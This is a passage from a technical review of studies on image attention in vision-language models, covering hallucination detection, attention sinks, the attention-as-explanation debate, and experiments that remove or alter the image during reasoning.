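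Their results for reducing hallucinations also suggest some caution. If their detector finds 80 percent of the hallucinated objects and masking removes two thirds of those, CHAIR_i should fall from 20.4 to about 11 percent. Masking alone lowered it only to 13.9 percent. Masking may have caused new hallucinations, or it may have removed fewer of the old ones than these figures imply.

If the model still produces a word after one region is covered, the word may not come from the language prior, since the model could then misread another region. The grey-image test that Chen, Yang and colleagues used removes every region at once, so it identifies errors from the prior more reliably.

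### Attending to the right place and answering wrongly

Models sometimes attend to the right evidence and still answer wrongly. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes an Audi logo with a fifth circle added to the usual four. Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended strongly to all five circles in its last layer but answered that there were four. It had probably learned the real logo so well that this outweighed what the picture showed. Liu and colleagues found similar cases, as did Mann and colleagues.

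Cao and colleagues traced one such error through the layers of LLaVA-1.5. They asked the model whether a cricket bat was under the batter's body. The correct answer was no, but the model answered yes with a probability of 0.58. Using the logit lens, they found that "yes" overtook "no" in the middle layers and stayed well ahead for much of the remaining computation. Attention to the image was high while this happened, and it peaked at the layer where the model was most confident in the wrong answer.

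To see whether this was typical, the researchers examined a set of questions that the model had answered wrongly on MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions. At the layer with the most image attention, the intermediate answer was correct in only 7.7 percent of these cases.

Cao and colleagues selected cases in which the final answer was wrong, which makes that figure less striking. Any layer that usually agrees with the final answer will score close to zero on these cases, but the same layer might be correct more than 90 percent of the time on questions the model got right. The result shows that high attention to the image can accompany a wrong answer. Determining whether attention is equally high for correct answers would require the same measurement on those.

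Cao and colleagues propose a measure of how abruptly attention changes between neighbouring patches. They arrange each head's weights on the image as a grid A and apply the Laplace operator K, which compares every patch with its neighbours. They then square the results, add them up, take the square root and average over the H heads:

$$E^{(\ell)}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left\|K*A^{(\ell,h)}\right\|$$

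For a single row of patches, the operator replaces each weight x_i with x_{i+1} − 2x_i + x_{i−1} and treats weights beyond the ends as zero. The weights in each of the three rows below sum to 0.30.

| Map | Weights | Laplacian energy |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Two separate patches | 0.15, 0, 0.15, 0 | 0.54 |
| One patch | 0, 0.30, 0, 0 | 0.73 |

Cao and colleagues interpret high energy as a sign of fragmented attention. But the map focused on one patch has the highest energy in the table, and that patch may be exactly where a small object is. Doubling all the weights also doubles the energy, so the measure depends on the amount of attention as well as its pattern.

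In the cricket example, the energy peaked around the layer where "yes" began to rise steadily. It was lowest at a later layer, the only one where "no" again ranked above "yes". The layer with the lowest energy gave the correct answer for 43 percent of the wrongly answered MME questions. This is again hard to interpret, since guessing yes or no at random would be right half the time.

Better evidence for Laplacian energy comes from using it to choose a layer. Cao and colleagues reduce hallucination by subtracting part of an intermediate layer's word scores from the final ones. Without the method, the average of CHAIR_i and CHAIR_s for LLaVA-1.5 was 32.7 percent. It fell to 26.2 percent when they chose the layer by Laplacian energy, but only to 30.4 percent when they chose it by total image attention. Always using layer 20 gave 29.0 percent, which was better than choosing by total attention.

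### A false statement in the model's reasoning

Errors can also enter through the text a model has already written. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) inserted one false sentence at the start of ten models' reasoning, such as "The boy's hair is long" for a photograph of a boy with short hair. The image remained available throughout. They counted only questions that the model answered correctly both without an inserted sentence and with a true one.

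After the false sentence, the models correctly answered only 49.8 percent of the questions about photographs, and 46.0 percent of their answers followed the false claim. An inserted sentence with no factual content left accuracy at 94 percent. Accuracy after the false sentence was higher on charts (69.1 percent) and on images of mathematics problems (77.6 percent).

Uncertainty about the picture doesn't explain these errors. Even on questions about photographs that a model had answered with a probability above 0.99, it recovered from a false statement only 47.5 percent of the time. When a written description replaced the photograph, recovery rose from 50 to 86 percent on questions the models could answer from either source. So the models can often correct a false statement, but they do so much less often when the evidence is visual.

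Lyu and colleagues tested whether the false sentence drew attention away from the image. They replayed the responses of four models with teacher forcing and measured image attention in four middle layers over the first 100 tokens after the inserted sentence. For each model and each of three kinds of images, they compared responses that recovered with responses that adopted the false claim. The difference was not statistically significant in nine of the 12 comparisons. In the other three, the recovered responses had 30 to 36 percent more image attention.

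The count of nine makes the case against an attention deficit look stronger than it is. Models adopted fewer false claims about charts and mathematics, so there is less data for those comparisons. Qwen3-VL-30B, for instance, adopted only 5.3 percent of the false claims about mathematics. The four comparisons on photographs are more precise and are evenly divided.

| Model, on photographs | Image attention, recovered | Image attention, adopted | 95% interval for the difference, in points |
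|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 6.6% | 4.9% | 1.10 to 2.37 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 5.5% | 4.1% | 0.87 to 1.82 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 8.1% | 8.6% | −1.05 to 0.04 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 6.6% | 6.9% | −0.92 to 0.23 |

A low-attention warning would have some value in the first two models and none in the others. Models also differ in whether attention to the object in question varies with the outcome. In MiMo-VL, patches inside the object's bounding box received 3.8 times as much attention as those outside when the model recovered, and 3.9 times as much when it adopted the claim. In InternVL3.5, the figures were 3.1 and 1.5.

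Lyu and colleagues also added the sentence "Let me check this condition against the image." On photographs, this improved recovery by 2 to 15 percentage points in all ten models. In a related test with four models, which presented the false claim as a condition of the problem, the sentence raised image attention, but the effect disappeared within about 30 tokens. Attention rose whether or not the response went on to correct the claim, so a short increase is a poor sign that the model has checked anything.

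These errors can't result from a long decline in image attention, because the false claim comes at the start. The study shows that a model can fail to use the image while still attending to it, but doesn't cover mistakes that arise after thousands of tokens of reasoning.

### Tasks on which low attention does predict errors

In *Don't Blink*, Raghu and Pandev (2026) measured attention over whole reasoning chains in two Qwen3-VL models and GLM-4.6V-Flash. They used 300 questions from each of three benchmarks: HallusionBench, which includes pictures altered to mislead; MMMU-Pro, which has exam-style questions; and MathVista, which has mathematics problems with diagrams. Image attention fell between the start of the reasoning and the end of the answer in at least 94 percent of responses for every model on every benchmark.

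The table compares wrong and correct answers by their image attention, summed over five points in the reasoning. A value of −1 means that wrong answers averaged one standard deviation less attention than correct ones.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3-VL-8B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | −1.05 | −0.75 | −0.89 |
| MMMU-Pro | −0.20 | −0.31 | −0.51 |
| MathVista | −0.07 | −0.11 | 0.01 |

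Image attention clearly differs between correct and wrong answers on HallusionBench, where a model has to keep checking the picture against what it expects. On MathVista, wrong answers began with more image attention than correct ones and later had slightly less, so the total does not show the change. Low image attention need not be a problem once a model has read the diagram and is only calculating.

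Raghu and Pandev also tested whether low attention is more dangerous when the model is confident. For each model and benchmark, they fitted

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_E E+\beta_V V+\beta_{EV}EV+\beta_L L$$

where p is the chance of a correct answer, E the entropy of the model's predictions, V its image attention and L the length of the response, all measured in standard deviations from their averages. A confident response with little attention to the image has negative E and negative V, so their product is positive. If β_EV is negative, this combination lowers the chance of a correct answer beyond the separate effects of E and V.

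On MMMU-Pro, β_EV was −0.41 for GLM and −0.61 for the larger Qwen model, both statistically significant. On MathVista, it was close to zero or slightly positive. A direct count gave a similar result, with more errors among confident low-attention answers on MMMU-Pro and none on MathVista, but each of these groups contained only two to eight responses.

Image attention was less useful in a practical test of which answers to accept. Raghu and Pandev accepted the 90 percent of answers whose entropy least suggested an error, rejected the 5 percent of those with the lowest image attention, and then loosened the entropy threshold to accept 90 percent again. They set up the rule on one benchmark and applied it to another. The rule lowered the error rate among accepted answers in 6 of 18 such transfers and raised it in 12. With GLM, the rate fell by 1.9 percentage points on MMMU-Pro and rose by the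 same amount on MathVista. Adding image attention to an entropy-based classifier improved its AUROC in only 4 of the 18 transfers.

A developer could apply the attention rule only to tasks that need the image throughout. But Raghu and Pandev treat the type of task as known, whereas a system in ordinary use would have to recognise it from the question.

### Which errors a low-attention warning can catch

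A warning based on total image attention is suited to catching errors in which the model stops using the image while the task still requires it, but it will generally miss errors in which the model attends to the image and misinterprets it.

| Error | Typical attention to the image | Value of a low-attention warning |
|---|---|---|
| The model loses track of the image during long reasoning | Low | Useful if the task needs the image throughout |
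| It names an object because the context suggests it | Varies with the layer and word position | Catches some, often because they come late |
| It accepts a false statement in its own reasoning | Similar or somewhat lower, depending on the model | Unreliable |
| It mistakes one thing for another | High, on the misread region | Little |
| It finds the right region but miscounts or misreads it | High, on the right region | Little |

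Misread regions could severely limit how well such a warning works on captions. Suppose they cause two thirds of hallucinated objects, as Wang and colleagues estimate for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and that these hallucinations come with the same image attention as real objects. Even if the warning ranked every other hallucination above every correct word, its AUROC would be only 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2, or 0.67. SVAR scores at least 0.74 on that model in the studies that report its AUROC on captions. Either misread regions do come with less image attention in the layers SVAR uses, or part of its score comes from something else, and word position is the obvious candidate.

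## Why attention weight and influence on the answer can differ

The image can receive a large share of attention yet have little influence on the answer, or receive a small share and have a lot. A head multiplies each attention weight by a value vector, which may be close to zero or may push the model toward a different answer. Text tokens can also hold information from the image, so a model can use the image while attending to text. Researchers argued over the gap between attention and influence in text-only models several years before LLaVA.

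### The dispute over attention as explanation

Many papers on text classifiers used to present a heat map of attention weights as an explanation of the output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether such maps are faithful, by which they meant that the weights indicate why the model made its prediction. They expected faithful weights to agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights to lead to different predictions.

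Their main models had a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions. They compared the attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure reliance directly by recording how much the output changes when a word is removed. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDB film reviews, τ averaged 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out scores.

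The agreement with gradients rose to about 0.65 when a simpler network processed each word separately. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network lowers the agreement because it mixes information from the whole text into the vector at each position. If so, a high weight at the position of "waste" may also reflect other words in the text.

To test the other expectation, they shuffled the weights of each text and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste". The search found weights that highlighted "was" instead, with the same prediction. Such alternatives existed for many texts in most datasets. The main exception was patients whom the model classified as diabetic from hospital notes, probably because a few words settle those cases. Serrano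 and Smith also questioned attention weights as a measure of importance that year, in *Is Attention Interpretable?*

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the experiments with alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately, bypassing the part of the model that computes them, so they hadn't shown that any trained model would produce such weights. A classifier that reduces a 179-word review to one number can also reach the same result with many different weightings, and finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

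Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. They first replaced the learned weights with equal ones, which barely lowered F1 for classifying news articles (from 0.964 to 0.960) but lowered it more for identifying diabetes (from 0.775 to 0.706). Changing the weights can't show much about attention on a task that doesn't need it. They then trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies with the starting point alone. On the diabetes task, it varied a lot for patients without the disease.

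Wiegreffe and Pinter ran a fairer version of Jain and Wallace's disputed experiment by training a whole model to imitate the original's predictions while attending differently. The model managed this, though its attention weights differed less from the original's than those found by Jain and Wallace's search. Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave fixed attention weights from various sources to a simple model that sees each word in isolation, and measured its F1 score.

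| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Short film reviews (SST) | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the most useful in three datasets, so they contain information about which words matter. In a fourth, on anaemia, the alternative weights did just as well, perhaps because they were more similar to the originals.

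The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish faithful explanations, which describe what the model did, from plausible ones, which make sense to a person but may not be faithful. They defend attention as a source of plausible explanations, and concede that the alternative attention weights they found should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation. How easy it is to find alternative weights depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter's training method failed to produce different weights for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

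Neither set of numbers applies directly to a multimodal model with a thousand heads in 32 layers. The undisputed findings are the most relevant here. Attention agreed only weakly with the effect of removing a word, and the agreement was better when each position held information about only one word.

### Attention sinks and short value vectors

A head's output is the sum of the value vectors v, each multiplied by its attention weight a:

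$$o=\sum_j a_j v_j$$

The table applies this to a made-up head that attends to an attention sink in the image, an ordinary image patch and a text token.

| Token | Weight | Length of value vector | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image sink | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Image patch | 0.1 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Text | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |

The image has 70 percent of the attention weight but only 43 percent of the summed lengths (0.23 out of 0.53). Nearly all of the image's share of the lengths comes from the ordinary patch, which has a sixth of the sink's weight.

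Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found image tokens that behave like this sink. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, some image tokens get high attention whether the current word is "knife" or "cup", and most of them show background. Their hidden states have extremely large values in the same two dimensions as the start token's, 1,415 and 2,533. Kang and colleagues count a token as a sink if its value in either dimension is at least 20 times the root mean square of its values over all dimensions.

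They then blocked attention from text to these sinks, which had little effect on the model's performance. Blocking the same number of random image tokens lowered it significantly. They also measured the length of the vector each image token adds to the residual stream, which corresponds to the last column of the table, and found it was much smaller for sinks than for other image tokens. Since sinks have high weights, their value vectors must be short.

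Kang and colleagues judge whether a head really attends to the picture by calculating the proportion of its image attention that goes to tokens other than sinks. In the example, this is 0.1/0.7, or 14 percent. Heads with a high proportion tended to attend to the object in question, while those with a low proportion had vague, scattered attention patterns. Studies that remove the start token before computing the image share should also remove image sinks, since otherwise they correct for sinks only in the text.

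*BOS Summary* points out that the start token comes first and can attend only to itself, so its vectors are the same whatever the picture shows, and attention to it can't convey anything about the input. Image sinks can attend to earlier patches, so they might hold some information about the picture. *BOS Summary* cites recent work suggesting that sinks can influence later computation, so measuring their contribution is safer than assuming it is zero.

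A sink can also affect the answer by taking up weight that would otherwise go to other tokens. If an experimenter blocks the sink in the example, the softmax rescales the other two weights to 0.25 and 0.75. The patch and the text then contribute 2.5 times as much as before, although their content has not changed.

*VisiPruner* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports an effect of this kind in the first two layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The model normally scores 61.95 percent on GQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs. Blocking all attention from text to the image in those layers lowered accuracy to 57.41 percent. Moving all of that attention onto one randomly chosen image token instead gave an accuracy of 61.98 percent. In these layers, the model needed an image token to receive the attention but hardly depended on what the other 575 contained.

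High attention is a better guide to influence in deeper layers. Hiding the 10 percent of image tokens with the most attention made no difference to GQA accuracy in layers 1 and 2, but lowered it from 61.95 to 54.09 percent in the middle layers, 9 to 15. Hiding the 10 percent with the least attention in those middle layers left accuracy at 61.93 percent. This supports scores such as SVAR that use the middle layers, and adds to the doubts about PAS, which by default uses only the first layer.

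### Image and text routes within a head

The length of a contribution doesn't show whether it makes the answer more or less likely. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, measure that effect for each head. They start by splitting the head's sum into an image route and a text route:

$$o=o_{\text{image}}+o_{\text{text}},\qquad o_{\text{image}}=\sum_{j\in\text{image}}a_jv_j,\qquad o_{\text{text}}=\sum_{j\in\text{text}}a_jv_j$$

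The split is exact, because every token belongs to one group or the other. It also survives the next step, in which the model combines the heads by a matrix multiplication, since multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying its parts and adding them. Cheng and colleagues then multiply each route by a gate g, which is normally 1. Setting a gate to 0 switches off one route in one head. If ℓ(g_image, g_text) is a score for the model's decision, the effects of the two routes are

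$$\Delta_{\text{image}}=\ell(1,1)-\ell(0,1),\qquad \Delta_{\text{text}}=\ell(1,1)-\ell(1,0)$$

ℓ is the log-probability of the current token in captions, and the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no" in yes-or-no questions. Switching off a route leaves all attention weights unchanged, so it avoids the rescaling that complicates blocking a sink.

Testing every head this way at every token would take thousands of runs, so they estimate the effects from a single gradient. G is the gradient of ℓ with respect to the head's output, and its dot product with a value vector shows how strongly that vector pushes the score up or down:

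$$\Delta_{\text{image}}\approx G\cdot o_{\text{image}}=\sum_{j\in\text{image}}a_j\,(G\cdot v_j)$$

The estimates were checked against exact measurements in 1,600 cases from 50 POPE questions. They had the right sign in 93 percent of cases for the image route and 90 percent for the text route. Their rank correlations with the exact measurements were 0.88 for the image route and 0.83 for the text route.

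The formula shows what attention leaves out. A token's effect is its weight multiplied by G·v, and the weight says nothing about the second factor. To compare the two routes, Cheng and colleagues define the Visual Reliance Index, or VRI:

$$\text{VRI}=\frac{|\Delta_{\text{image}}|}{|\Delta_{\text{image}}|+|\Delta_{\text{text}}|+\varepsilon}$$

The tiny constant ε only prevents division by zero. Suppose the head from the earlier table helps predict "microwave", and the patch shows a cupboard door.

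| Token | Weight | G·v | Effect on "microwave" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image sink | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Image patch | 0.1 | −1.5 | −0.15 |
| Text | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |

The VRI is 0.15/(0.15 + 0.24), or 0.38, although the image gets 70 percent of the attention. The image makes "microwave" less likely, but the text outweighs it. The VRI doesn't show this conflict, because it would be the same if the patch's effect were +0.15 instead of −0.15.

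The effects of different patches can also cancel. If two patches each get half of the attention and have G·v of +1 and −1, the head attends only to the image, yet the image has no net effect. Conversely, a patch with little attention can have a large effect if its G·v is large. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a high image share is neither sufficient nor necessary for a head to matter to the decision. Still, the size of the estimated effect can't exceed the image share times the largest absolute value of G·v, so a head that gives the image no attention has no image route, whatever the value vectors are.

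They also prove that attention weights alone can't determine the direction of the effect, because reversing every image value vector reverses the effect and leaves the weights unchanged. Like Jain and Wallace's alternative weights, this shows what can happen, but not whether it happens in trained models. On the POPE questions about frequently occurring objects, the rank correlation between a head's image share and the size of its image effect was 0.58. Image share is therefore a moderate guide to the size of the effect, as expected when the effect is a weighted sum.

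Their evidence about direction is weaker. The image effect was negative in 50.3 percent of cases, and in 51.5 percent among the tenth with the highest image share. Cheng and colleagues take this to mean that heads with high image attention often provide evidence against the decision. But for yes-or-no questions, they define a negative effect as a push toward "no", which is the correct answer to half of POPE's questions. An image effect that always favored the correct answer would therefore also be negative half the time. Separate figures for present and absent objects would show whether this explains the result.

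Cheng and colleagues also object that the image share can rise merely because text tokens' scores fall. This is dilution in reverse, but it still changes the head's output, because the model multiplies the value vectors by the final weights. If dilution by added text halves every image token's weight, it also halves what the head takes directly from the image, even though the image tokens' scores haven't changed. Whether the answer suffers depends on the other heads and on what the text contains.

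Their method for reducing hallucination, Causal Route Gating, weakens the text route in the heads with the lowest VRI among those whose two routes push in opposite directions. In LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions, CHAIR_i fell from 15.9 to 11.2 percent while the share of real objects mentioned stayed about the same, but each token took 2.27 times as long to generate.

In their account, hallucination is typical of heads in which the text supports the word and the image opposes it. Correcting only those heads lowered CHAIR_s from 52.8 to 34.7 percent. But correcting only the heads with the opposite conflict, in which the image supports the word and the text opposes it, lowered CHAIR_s almost as much, to 35.2 percent. Weakening text in selected heads therefore helps, but these results don't show that the first kind of conflict is what causes hallucinations.

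### Image content in text tokens

The text route includes everything a head takes from text positions, even information that originally came from the image. If the question's tokens have already taken up information from the image, a later head that attends to them is using the image through its text route. The VRI counts this as reliance on text, and so does every measure of direct attention to the image. Jain and Wallace's recurrent networks had the same problem, because the vector at one position also contained information from other positions.

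Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention Distribution to Information Flow for Hallucination Mitigation*, estimate that text tokens absorb more than 80 percent of the visual information by the final layers. They studied LLaVA-1.5 writing captions and used a method called attention rollout, which follows each input token's contribution from layer to layer:

$$F^{\ell}=\frac{I+W^{\ell}}{2}\,F^{\ell-1}$$

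F records how much each input contributes to each position, W contains the attention weights averaged over heads, and the identity matrix I represents the content a position already has. Zhao and colleagues then rescale each input's contributions to sum to one. Suppose the input is one image patch and one word, and the word gives the patch 0.30 of its attention in every layer. After one layer, the patch contributes 1 to its own position and 0.15 to the word's, so the word's share of the patch's total contribution is 0.15/1.15, or 13 percent. That share rises to 22 percent after two layers and almost 50 percent after 32.

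The rise in this example comes entirely from the rollout formula, which uses only the attention weights, so it would be the same if the patch were a sink with a value vector of zero. The formula also assumes an equal split between old and new content. Because the 80 percent figure is computed from the attention weights, it can't show that they misrepresent the flow of information.

Zhao and colleagues' other check is more convincing because it doesn't rely on attention weights. They hid the image tokens from a chosen layer onward and compared the model's predictions after the words "The image depicts" with its normal ones. The predictions changed a lot when the hiding started at an early layer, but little when it started at a late one. By the late layers, the text positions already held most of the image information the model used to predict the next word. But each new token goes through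 all the layers, so it can take further information from the image.

One paper concludes that models should attend more to text, which gets only about a fifth of all attention in its measurements. But it compares text with all other tokens combined. If those include the start token, as seems likely, much of the remaining attention may go to that token, which acts as an attention sink, rather than to the image.

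Their method increases attention to text tokens that already receive a lot of it, and is combined with an existing technique for reducing reliance on language priors. On long captions from LLaVA-1.5, that technique alone lowered CHAIR_i from 16.4 to 11.7 percent, and the combination lowered it to 9.0. The combination also reduced the share of real objects mentioned, from 75.0 percent with the technique alone to 68.3, so part of the gain may come from more cautious captions. Still, hallucinations fell when attention to text rose, which is hard to explain if more attention to text always means less use of the image.

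Fan and colleagues tested how much generated tokens need direct access to the image. They let LLaVA-1.5-7B process the whole prompt, then removed the image from its memory before it continued writing. On MM-Vet, a benchmark with longer answers, the model's score fell from 31.2 to 26.1. When they removed the image only from layers 9 to 15, the score was 28.3. The prompt's text tokens may therefore hold much of the information needed for the answers, although some of the 26.1 points may come from questions the model could answer without the picture.

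### Question tokens as carriers

The clearest evidence for this indirect path comes from *Back to the Question* (Huynh, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), which gave models a question about one image together with up to five irrelevant images. The irrelevant images lowered accuracy, and naming the right image in the prompt recovered little of the loss. Huynh and colleagues then traced how the irrelevant content reached the answer in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

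At the position where the model produces its answer, more than 90 percent of attention went to text. Images got an average of 3.6 percent when there was one image and 5.1 percent when there were six. Attention to the question peaked at 46 percent in layer 14. The question's tokens gave 10 to 15 percent of their own attention to the images, and the relevant image got a smaller share of that as the number of irrelevant images increased.

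To test which connections mattered, they blocked attention in layers 9 to 17. They used 2,323 questions that the model answered correctly with one image but not with all six, and 4,118 that it answered correctly in both cases.

| Blocked path from the irrelevant images | Errors repaired | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| To all other tokens | 56% | 5% |
| To text tokens | 47% | 5% |
| To the answer position only | 3% | 2% |

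Blocking the direct path from the irrelevant images to the answer corrected almost none of the errors, while blocking the paths from those images to text corrected nearly half. In this model, information from the irrelevant images therefore reached the answer mainly through other text tokens. However, the experiment traced only unwanted information, and information from the right image may use the direct path more. The answers were also short and multiple-choice, so the model had little opportunity to attend to the image again while writing.

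Attention at the answer position barely changed when irrelevant images were added, although the share of questions the model answered correctly under every ordering of the options fell from 70.7 to 51.4 percent. Additional training raised the share with six images to 67.0 percent. After this training, the question tokens' total attention to images was about the same, but more of it went to the relevant image.

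Question tokens probably can't replace the image for every purpose. Huynh and colleagues cite an earlier study by Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, who found that these tokens store global information about an image, while the model gets fine details directly from the image tokens. The question tokens might be enough for the model to recognize a kitchen, but not to read the label on a jar.

### What a shift toward the prompt can mean

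If attention moves from the image to the prompt during a response, the model may be using the image less, or it may be using image information stored in the prompt tokens. Only prompt tokens that come after the image can contain this information, which usually means the question but not the system prompt.

The ratio V/(V+P), which compares attention to the image with attention to the whole prompt, does not distinguish between the start token, the system prompt and the question. If the ratio falls because attention to the start token or the system prompt rises, the head takes less from the image, both directly and through the prompt. A fall caused by more attention to the question is ambiguous. Anyone who reports the ratio should therefore calculate it separately for the system prompt and the question, and state where the image is in the sequence.

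This affects how to interpret two of the findings on long responses. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that longer reasoning came with more attention to the instruction, particularly toward its end. The last tokens of an instruction can draw on both the picture and nearly all of the question, so they may well carry image content, and the shift needn't mean that the model relies less on the image. Goel and colleagues found that attention to the image fell relative to the prompt in most of their charts. This is more worrying, because the tokens of a short instruction are unlikely to hold the coordinates of hundreds of points, and the model has to get them from the image tokens.

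The prompt's tokens also take up image content before the model starts writing, and their vectors then stay fixed, so they can't add a detail that becomes relevant only halfway through a chain of reasoning. Generated tokens can add it if the model attends to the image while writing them, and later tokens can then get the detail from the text. But a generated token can also carry a misreading of the image. Attention to earlier text can therefore mean reliance on the image, on a mistaken description of it, or on the language prior, and the weights look the same in all three cases.

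## Testing reliance on the image by removing or changing inputs

To test whether an answer relies on the image, researchers change the image, the text or part of the model and see whether the answer changes. These tests can distinguish cases where the attention weights look the same. In most of these tests, the image has less effect later in the response. When the image conflicts with text the model has already written, the answer usually matches the text.

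### What to measure and what to compare it with

The simplest test replaces the image from the start. With the earlier text x fixed by teacher forcing, the quantity to compute is the change in the log-probability of the answer y when image I becomes I′:

$$\Delta=\log p(y\mid I,x)-\log p(y\mid I',x)$$

If the probability of "microwave" falls from 0.60 to 0.55, Δ is 0.09. If it falls to 0.05, Δ is 2.48. A negative Δ means the original image made the answer less likely. Accuracy is a coarser measure because it reflects only changes large enough to alter the answer, and gains on some questions can offset losses on others.

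*Rethinking Token-Level Policy Optimization for Multimodal Chain-of-Thought* (2026) measures how far the hidden state of each token in a response shifts when the image is removed. The shift is larger for tokens whose hidden states resemble those of the image tokens than for tokens the model is uncertain about.

| Test | Quantity | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the image from the start | Change in the answer's log-probability | A different picture with the same answer |
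| Remove the image partway | Loss of accuracy at each removal point | Accuracy with no image at all |
| Change the image partway | Share of answers that fit the new image | Accuracy on the new image alone |
| Contradict the image in the prompt | Share of answers that follow the prompt | The same question without the false claim |
| Switch off heads | Change in the answer's score | The same number of random heads from the same layers |

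Unnatural inputs can make any of these tests misleading. Models are rarely trained on grey rectangles or questions about missing pictures, so an answer may change because the input is unusual rather than because information is missing. Deleting the image tokens also shifts attention weight to the remaining tokens, as blocking an attention sink does.

Replacing the photograph with other real photographs of the same size avoids much of this. Suppose the word "oven" loses 0.3 in log-probability when the new picture shows another kitchen with an oven, and 2.1 when it shows a kitchen without one. The oven then accounts for about 1.8 of the 2.1 drop, and other differences between the pictures account for the rest. Comparing accuracy with and without the image, as Wu and colleagues did on MMMU-Pro, doesn't separate these effects.

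### Removing the image during a response

In *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed the image at different points in the reasoning of QVQ-72B-Preview. They used MathVista questions, excluding the 30.9 percent that the model could answer from the text alone. They divided each normal response into eight equal parts, kept the first k parts as fixed text, and had the model finish without the image.

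Accuracy was 43.1 percent when the image stayed throughout and 40.9 percent when it was removed halfway through. Removing it early lowered accuracy by about 20 points. Sun and colleagues describe the loss as roughly proportional to e^(−k). If that held exactly, the 2.2-point loss at the halfway mark would imply a loss of about 16 points at the quarter mark.

Their attention curves also show the image's share declining, with some fluctuation between layers, although the model still attends clearly to the image one eighth of the way into the reasoning. In several examples from layer 16, the image has almost vanished from the attention map after the first 20 percent of the tokens. If the formula is even roughly right, the image still mattered when those maps hardly showed it.

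The paper's remedy is to put a compressed copy of the image back into the sequence halfway through, with a sentence such as "Let me see the image again". Models trained this way scored an average of 3.4 points higher than the previous best on five mathematics benchmarks. They were also trained on about 200,000 selected reasoning chains, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the image again.

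In November 2026, Sammani and Deligiannis took the eight models whose attention they had measured and removed the image after a fixed number of generated tokens. The table shows Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy in percent. LogicVista contains visual logic problems, and the other two benchmarks cover mathematics and misleading pictures.

| Image removed after | LogicVista | WeMath | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|
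| Never | 51.6 | 74.3 | 75.7 |
| 50 tokens | 27.9 | 67.6 | 74.2 |
| 100 tokens | 35.5 | 70.3 | 75.5 |
| 200 tokens | 46.0 | 73.6 | 75.6 |
| 300 tokens | 47.5 | 73.9 | 75.6 |

Sammani and Deligiannis conclude that the image influences the output mostly during the first few tens of generated tokens, and that removing it from about token 200 onward has little effect on performance. The HallusionBench results fit this well. On LogicVista, however, removing the image at token 100 still lowered the score by 16 points, although attention to the image had peaked long before. A model can therefore keep relying on the image well after its attention to it has peaked.

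The small losses at later points are also partly due to short responses. On HallusionBench, Qwen3-VL-4B wrote an average of 109 tokens, so most of its responses ended before removal at token 200 could affect them. If removal lowers overall accuracy by 2 points but only a fifth of responses reach the removal point, accuracy among those responses falls by 10 points. A fairer figure would include only questions on which the normal response continued past the removal point.

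The two studies also remove different things. Sun and colleagues restart the model without the image and give it the earlier reasoning as a prompt, so it has only the image content stated in that text. Sammani and Deligiannis delete the image tokens but keep the stored keys and values of the text tokens, which the model computed while the image was present. These can hold image content that is missing from the text. Running both versions on the same responses would show how much of this unstated content the model carries forward in the keys and values.

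Some tests remove the image from only some of a model's layers. When Sammani and Deligiannis removed it from the last five layers throughout the response, accuracy hardly changed, which is consistent with the low attention to the image in those layers. Removing it from the last 15 layers of Qwen3-VL-32B halved accuracy on LogicVista, to 25.7 percent. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) finds that cutting off the image tokens at an early layer harms answers that follow a reasoning chain more than single-token answers. It suggests that the model uses the image repeatedly during a reasoning chain, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model needs the image only at the start.

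### Ignoring the image or having written it down

A small drop in performance after the image is removed could mean that the model no longer uses the image, even when it should, or that it has already written down the information it needs from it. Sun and colleagues favour the first explanation, which they call "visual forgetting", but the second would produce the same result.

An experimenter could separate the two by taking a half-finished response, replacing every statement the model made about the picture with neutral text of the same length, and letting the model continue with and without the image. The accuracies in this table are made up.

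| Image | Written observations | Model has notes but can look again | Model no longer uses the image | Answer needs neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Kept | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| Removed | Kept | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Present | Deleted | 40 | 15 | 41 |
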